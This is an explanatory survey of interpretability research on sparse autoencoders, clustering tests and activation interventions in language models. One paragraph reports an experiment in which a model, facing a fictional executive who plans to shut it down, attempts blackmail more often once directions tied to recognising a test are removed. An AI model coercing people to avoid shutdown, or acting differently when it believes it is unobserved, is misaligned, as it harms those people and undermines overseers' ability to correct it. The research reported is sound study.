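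Korznikov and colleagues' test on artificial data is stronger evidence against relying on reconstruction. They built 100-dimensional data from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four kinds of autoencoder of exactly the right size. When all features were equally common, three kinds explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features; one found 3 of the 3,200. The fourth kind, which keeps a fixed number of units active on every input, found 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, all four explained 71% of the variance, but the best found only 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, mostly the most common ones. They describe their work as a critique of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not a rejection of the method.

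Researchers also need a random baseline when they compare autoencoders trained with different seeds. Suppose two groups of units span p and q dimensions of a d-dimensional space. Their overlap can be scored as the average squared cosine of the angles between the two subspaces. For random subspaces, the expected score is max(p, q)/d. Delisle and Tan found an overlap of 0.683 in GPT-2, where the units spanned 455 of 768 dimensions and random subspaces of that size would score 0.592. In Qwen-2.5-7B the overlap was only 0.358, but random subspaces would score 0.041. The Qwen result is therefore much stronger evidence of a reproducible subspace, despite the lower score.

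Searching a dictionary for units that predict a label such as "toxic" raises a related problem, because testing 10,000 irrelevant units at the 5% threshold would produce about 500 false positives. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) adapts a statistical method called knockoffs, which gives each unit an artificial counterpart. The counterparts have the same correlations as the real units but no connection of their own to the label. Selecting only units that clearly outperform their counterparts limits the expected proportion of false positives. To make the calculation feasible, the method first keeps only the units with the highest average activation, so it could discard a unit that rarely activates before testing it.

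### Testing clusters on the points that defined them

Researchers may also want to test whether two clusters differ significantly. An ordinary test for a difference in means assumes that the groups were defined before anyone saw the data, but k-means defines the groups using the same positions that the test then compares.

Given 100 points from a single Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, k-means would cut them at the middle. The upper half averages about 0.80 and the lower half about −0.80, so the means differ by about 1.60. For two groups of 50 chosen in advance, the standard error of the difference would be 0.2. The observed difference is eight times that, so a test that uses this standard error gives a p-value of around 10⁻¹⁵, even though all the points come from one population. More data make the problem worse, because the difference stays at about 1.60 while the standard error shrinks.

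Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, demonstrated the problem with 2,000 simulated data sets. Each was a single Gaussian cloud of 100 points in two dimensions, which they divided into three clusters. The ordinary test reported differences between the clusters far too often.

Splitting the sample protects a variance share from overfitting, but it does not fix the circularity of testing clusters on the same values used to assign them. Suppose we find the cut using half of the points, then assign the other half to the two clusters and test only those. The new points above the cut still average about 0.80 and those below it about −0.80, because we assigned them by position.

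Gao, Bien and Witten's remedy is selective inference, which takes into account that the data chose the hypothesis. Their p-value answers a conditional question: among data sets that would have produced these same two clusters, how often would the means be at least this far apart if the true means were equal? To calculate it, they keep the rest of the data fixed and imagine pushing the two clusters together or pulling them apart along the line between their means. They find the set S of distances at which the algorithm would still return the same clusters, and compare the observed distance only with others in S:

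p = P(distance ≥ observed distance, and distance in S) / P(distance in S)

The probabilities apply when two groups have equal true means. In one of their examples, the observed distance is 4, and S contains every distance of 2.8 or more.

When the Gaussian is cut at the middle, the two halves touch. Suppose pushing their means together by 0.02 would send a point across the boundary. S then starts at 1.58, and the p-value is the chance of a distance of at least 1.60 divided by the chance of at least 1.58. Both chances are tiny, but their ratio is about 0.45, so the test correctly gives a non-significant result. If there were a wide gap between the groups, they could be pushed much closer before the clusters changed, so S would start well below the observed distance and the p-value could be very small.

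*Selective inference for k-means clustering* (2022) extends the test to k-means. *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023) covers comparisons of clusters on one variable at a time, such as one entry of the activation vector.

In Gao, Bien and Witten's basic model, each point is a true position plus independent noise of equal variance in every direction. But activations usually have very unequal variances across directions, and tokens from the same passage are not independent. More fundamentally, an activation has no measurement noise, since the same text always produces the same vector. The researcher must therefore decide how much of the variance to treat as noise, and the p-value depends on that choice. As with SigClust, a small p-value would not show a gap between the clusters.

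## Interventions: whether variance share tracks what the model uses

A pattern that no null model reproduces may still play no part in the language model's predictions. Researchers test this with interventions. They change an activation partway through the model, let the remaining layers run as usual, and see how the output changes. The share of variance changed doesn't reliably predict the size of the effect, which can be large for a small share and almost zero for a large one.

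### Variance and influence in two dimensions

Suppose an activation has two entries, a and b, which vary independently around zero with variances of 99 and 1. The model uses the activation to choose between two words, and the log-odds of the first word are 4b. Entry a has no effect on the choice, even though it accounts for 99% of the variance. The first word's probability depends only on b, rising from 2% when b is one standard deviation below zero to 98% when it is one standard deviation above.

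A reconstruction that keeps a exactly and sets b to zero explains 99% of the variance, but a model running on it would always assign each word a probability of 50%. Keeping only b preserves every prediction while explaining 1% of the variance. If both entries are Gaussian, k-means with two clusters splits the activations by their value of a and explains about 63% of the variance, yet the model's predictions are the same on average in both clusters.

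Suppose the log-odds are w·x for an activation x. Moving x by one standard deviation along a unit vector v changes the log-odds by √λ (w·v), where λ is the variance along v. The variance share depends only on λ, while the effect also depends on w, which comes from the model's weights.

Recording activations without changing them can mislead. If a and b were correlated and the model used only b, a would still predict the model's choice, and a researcher might conclude that the model uses a. Changing a while holding b fixed would show that it doesn't. In a real model the test is harder to interpret, because a direction with no direct effect on the output may still affect it through the many later layers that take the activation as input.

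### Swapping part of a concept

The clearest measurements of this kind come from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, whose word directions hold only 6–7% of the variance of a typical concept vector. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it in one word. Just before the answer, which might be "soccer", they swapped the activation's soccer component for an equally large rugby component and checked whether "rugby" rose into the model's top five outputs. They tried this with the pure word directions, with the part of each concept vector inside the J-space, and with the part outside it, which holds the remaining 93% of the variance.

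A second experiment used prompts with an unstated intermediate step. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to work out that the animal is a spider. Swapping the word direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. For 90 prompts of this type, the researchers built a vector for each intermediate concept by averaging activations from other prompts that implied it. The J-space usually held 10–15% of this vector's variance.

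| Part swapped | Target reaches the top five when naming an item | Answer changes to match the new intermediate concept |
|---|---|---|
| Pure word directions | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| The rest of the vector | 5% | 28% |
| The rest, with word coordinates clamped | 0% | 6% |

Clamping means holding the activation's coordinates along the relevant word directions at their values from the unmodified run, so that later layers cannot write the new concept there. Most of the 28% disappears under the clamp, which suggests the rest of the vector affects the answer mainly by changing the word coordinates in later layers. The clamp is a severe test, though, because it also preserves the original concept, which pushes the model towards its original answer.

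The results for naming an item partly follow from the method, because the lens selects directions for their effect on the words a model outputs. The results for intermediate concepts are stronger evidence, because the swapped word is not the answer. The direction for "spider" might have contained some of the direction for "8", but swapping intermediates took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swapping answers, so such overlap is unlikely to be the main explanation.

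In the naming experiment, Gurnee and colleagues also rescaled all the changes to the same length. The J-space component is naturally much shorter than the rest of the vector, so rescaling made it relatively larger. The gap between 59% and 5% therefore measures the effect of equally large changes in different directions, not how much each part contributes at its natural size.

The weights partly explain why these directions have so much effect. Each layer contains an MLP block, which transforms the activation at each position separately. When Gurnee and colleagues fed single directions into the next MLP block, it responded up to about ten times as strongly to word directions as to random ones in the middle layers. In the two-entry example, this corresponds to a large weight on b.

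### Tasks that survive without the word directions

The same study provides good evidence that the model also relies heavily on variance outside the J-space. In one test, the model read a Spanish passage, and the researchers replaced the word direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while it read the question that followed. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage, and it still detected when someone had inserted a French sentence. Results were similar across eight passages.

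In another test, the model continued text with line breaks at a fixed width, which requires counting the characters in each line. Number words were almost absent from the lens during this task, and changing any count in the forties to one in the sixties did not move the line break. When the model was asked how many characters the line had, number words appeared and the same change moved the answer from 46 to 65. The model must therefore have broken the lines using a count stored outside the word directions.

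Gurnee and colleagues then removed the ten most active word directions at every position over a range of layers, sparing the directions for words the model was about to output. The heaviest version, which covered the widest range of layers, reduced accuracy on questions with an intermediate step from nearly perfect to nearly zero, but it changed the next-word prediction much less at most positions in ordinary text. The effects on 14 tasks fell into three groups.

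| Effect of the ablation on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Scores stay at or near normal, even in the heaviest version | Multiple-choice knowledge questions, odd-one-out, finding an answer in a passage, sentiment, judging whether a sentence is grammatical |
| Scores fall well below those of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, without ablation | Caesar ciphers, analogies, summaries, trivia, questions with an intermediate step, translation, sonnets |
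| Scores fall much less when the model writes out its reasoning | School mathematics problems with written reasoning, and the same problems answered directly |

Written reasoning probably helps because the model can put intermediate results into the text instead of holding them in its activations.

The surviving tasks may still depend partly on the J-space, because about 25 word directions are typically active at once and removing ten leaves many in place. Gurnee and colleagues describe the surviving tasks as automatic, but they also suggest that "automatic" could be defined, for a language model, as independent of the J-space. That definition would make it trivially true that automatic tasks survive.

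In a fictional scenario, Sonnet 4.5 learned that an executive who planned to shut the model down that day was having an affair. When the researchers removed the directions for 28 words and word fragments, such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation", the share of responses whose reasoning called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none to 13 out of 180. An auditor who ranked directions by variance would have had little reason to look at these directions.

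### Replacing activations with their reconstructions

To test whether a sparse autoencoder preserves what the model uses, researchers replace the original activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions and measure the model's loss. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. With an early set of autoencoders for GPT-2 Small, the loss rose from about 3.3 to at most 3.6. A rise of 0.3 means the probability of the correct token typically fell by about a quarter.

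Papers often convert the loss into a percentage:

loss recovered = (L_removed − L_reconstructed) / (L_removed − L_original)

L_removed is the loss when the activation is replaced by zeros. This score can make serious damage look small. Suppose the original loss is 2, the loss with reconstructions is 3, and the loss with zeros is 13. The autoencoder recovers 91% of the loss, but the model typically gives the correct token only 37% of the probability it gave with the original activation.

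The share of variance explained can improve while behaviour gets worse. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a research log, reports this pattern in the middle layers of the residual stream when the number of active units stays fixed as scale increases. The log attributes the pattern to growing activation variance. If the squared error doubled from 10 to 20 while the variance rose from 100 to 400, the share explained would still rise from 90% to 95%. The log recommends judging autoencoders mainly by the model's loss, and does not claim to have found a limit on what autoencoders can explain.

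*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* tests whether the linear and non-linear parts of the remainder affect the loss differently. Engels, Smith and Tegmark separately added each part back to the reconstruction at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Both parts are large mixtures of many directions, and each restored performance roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear part perhaps restored a little more than expected.

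This does not show that the model stores information in the non-linear part. If an autoencoder adds a spurious vector to its reconstruction, the remainder contains the negative of that vector. Adding the remainder back cancels the mistake, which improves performance even though the original activation held nothing in that direction.

### Random errors of equal size

In 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced residual-stream activations in GPT-2 Small with either autoencoder reconstructions or random points at the same distance from the original. On average, the reconstructions changed the model's predicted probabilities 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, measured by KL divergence. The ratio stayed above 2 when he changed only one token, so the gap did not come from errors building up across the text. He also ruled out the shrinkage of unit strengths as the cause. For autoencoders trained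 on the outputs of attention heads, the ratio was 0.9 to 1.7.

This seemed to show that autoencoders lose exactly what the model's output most depends on. But Engels, Smith and Tegmark report that later studies found the gap disappeared when the random errors pointed along the difference between two real activations. Stefan Heimersheim had found that changes in directions drawn uniformly at random affected GPT-2 Small much less than random changes with the same covariance as real activations.

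Suppose 50 of GPT-2 Small's 768 activation dimensions held nearly all the variance. Noise spread evenly across all 768 would put only about 6.5% of its squared length into those 50, while noise with the activations' covariance would put nearly all of it there. If the model responds mainly to those 50 dimensions, evenly spread noise will seem harmless. Gurnee's baseline was therefore probably too mild, and his result is weak evidence that autoencoder errors are unusually damaging.

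The same finding gives variance share some support, because directions in which activations vary a lot seem, on average, to affect the output more than directions chosen uniformly from the whole space. But the J-space experiments show that we can infer little about particular directions from this average.

### Syntax and meaning in loud and quiet directions

Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, study what kind of information lies in high- and low-variance directions. They measure variance among the model's fixed output vectors, not among its activations, so their results do not measure the share of activation variance that any concept holds.

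They projected activations from 500 English sentences onto the top tenth and the bottom tenth of these directions by variance, and trained classifiers to recognise parts of speech from each projection. In six of eight models, accuracy was 1.6 to 5.2 percentage points higher with the high-variance directions. In the other two, both Qwen 2.5 models, it was 1.4 and 1.9 points higher with the low-variance directions. Either tenth gave an accuracy between 51% and 64%, compared with 78–86% for the whole activation, so grammatical information is spread widely, with slightly more of it in the high-variance directions in most models. On Chinese text, the low-variance directions did better in both models tested, including a Qwen 3 model in which the high-variance directions had done better on English.

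They also computed vectors for 27 concepts from word pairs, such as a country and its capital, and found that these vectors lie mostly in lower-variance directions. If we add directions in order of decreasing variance, we have to cover 93% of the variance, on average across 17 models, to capture half of a concept vector's squared length. For a random vector, we have to cover only 76%. However, 16 of the 27 concepts are grammatical, such as the past tense of verbs, and the vectors for verb forms did not lie in higher-variance directions than those for meaning. The evidence supports a difference between concept vectors and random vectors much better than it supports a division between syntax and meaning.

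Acharya and colleagues tested the effect on output by adding the loud and quiet parts of each concept vector separately to the model's activations. At one strength in Gemma 2 2B, the loud part raised perplexity, the exponential of the loss, by 4.8% and the quiet part raised it by 1.8%. Two Llama models showed the same pattern, but Qwen 2.5 3B and Mistral 7B did not. The researchers chose which strengths to report after seeing all the results.

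Some asymmetry is expected whatever information these directions hold. Moving a final-layer activation one unit along a direction changes the tokens' scores most when the output vectors have large components in that direction, and the study calls such directions high-variance. So a larger disruption from changing the high-variance part is weak evidence that it holds syntactic information. The lack of a consistent difference in Qwen and Mistral is more surprising.

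### Centroids inserted into Qwen

There is much less intervention evidence for k-means clusters. The researcher who clustered activations from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct replaced the activation at a prompt's last token with a cluster's centroid, stretched to match the original activation's distance from the mean. The write-up shows two examples.

- One cluster mostly contained the token "org" in the names of Java software packages. The prompt ended with "import java", and the model normally went on to import packages beginning with "java". With the centroid inserted, it continued as though the prompt had ended with "org".
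- Another cluster contained full stops at the ends of sentences. The prompt stopped at "was", in the middle of a sentence. With the centroid inserted, the model began its continuation with a capital letter, as if starting a new sentence.

Two examples are too few to show how often the method works, and they don't test whether the cluster boundary matters. The centroid is an average of activations for the same kind of token, so it probably keeps most of what identifies that token. Inserting one real activation for "org" might have the same effect, and so might inserting the average of any group of nearby points in a smooth cloud.

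A better test would be to move an activation in small steps from one centroid to its neighbour. If the output stayed the same most of the way and changed sharply near the boundary, the model would be treating the two sides differently. If it changed steadily, the boundary would probably be a product of the clustering algorithm. Running the same test between random pairs of points inside one cluster would show whether sharp changes occur there too.

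### Activations that no text would produce

An intervention can create an activation that the model would never compute from any text. After a swap, for example, the word coordinates may represent France while most of the concept vector still represents China. An average of activations can also be unlike any real one. In a Gaussian cloud with variance 1 in each of 100 dimensions, nearly all points are between 8.6 and 11.4 from the mean, so a centroid at a distance of 3 would be atypical. Stretching the centroid to a typical distance, as the Qwen researcher did, does not restore the detail lost in averaging.

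Heimersheim found that GPT-2 Small responds differently to artificial activations. When he rotated real activations in random directions, the output barely changed until the angle reached about 40°. When he started from artificial points with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the output began to change immediately. He suggests that the model corrects small errors, which would be useful if many features share one space and interfere with each other. But he acknowledges that GPT-2 may just behave strangely on activations unlike those it normally computes.

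These plateaus make it harder to interpret a change that has no effect. The model may not use the direction, or the change may have been too small to leave the plateau. In verbal reports, it is more likely that the model doesn't use the part of a concept vector outside the J-space. When the model had to report an implanted thought, adding this part produced few correct reports, even at several times the strength that worked for the J-space part.

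The best defence of the swap experiments is that the new outputs are specific. A damaged model might give a wrong number of legs, but it would rarely answer 6 just when the new animal was an ant. Swapping France for China changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent to the correct ones for China. But the swaps often failed. Across 16 questions of this kind, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded, and doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101.

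Later layers may also turn an artificial activation into a more normal one. Gurnee and colleagues mixed the input vectors of two countries in different proportions. In early layers, the activation moved smoothly from one country to the other as the proportions changed. From about 38% of the way through the model, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them.

### Structure in the text and structure in the computation

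Heimersheim worries that the units of a sparse autoencoder may describe the training data instead of the model's computation. An autoencoder reduces its error by learning whatever varies often in the activations. If legal documents are common in the text, a unit for legal language will reduce the error whether or not any later layer uses the unit's direction. The same argument applies to k-means, which places centroids where there are many activations.

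In the two-entry example, a might record whether the text is a legal document. An unsupervised method would find this entry first, and people could label it correctly, but the model's next word would depend on b. Heap and colleagues' random networks are a more extreme case. The networks had learned nothing from text, but autoencoders trained on their activations still had readable units.

Because a trained model has limited space, it may keep little information that it doesn't use. This is plausible for information that later layers have to compute, but less so for information about the current word. The residual stream starts with the word's vector and may carry traces of it to the end, whether or not they are useful.

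Heimersheim proposes finding features by looking for the directions in which a small change alters the output most. In a preliminary check, the output was more sensitive to a change towards another real activation than to nearby changes that mixed in two random directions. But two random directions cover very little of a 768-dimensional space. He later became less confident that changes towards real activations have special effects, because the choice of baseline might explain much of the difference.

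A test based on the weights depends less on the choice of text. Gurnee and colleagues fed the directions of sparse autoencoder units into the next MLP block. Units closely aligned with the J-space produced the largest responses, while the least aligned half produced about the same response as random directions. The least aligned units may still matter, because attention heads and later layers can also use them, and an MLP block may respond to a combination of directions even if it barely responds to each one alone.

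A direction that clearly affects the output is still only one part of a mechanism. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 at successively later layers, and further interventions confirmed that the model used the intermediate results in this order. To explain the calculation, researchers would still have to work out how the weights add 4 to 17 and double the result.
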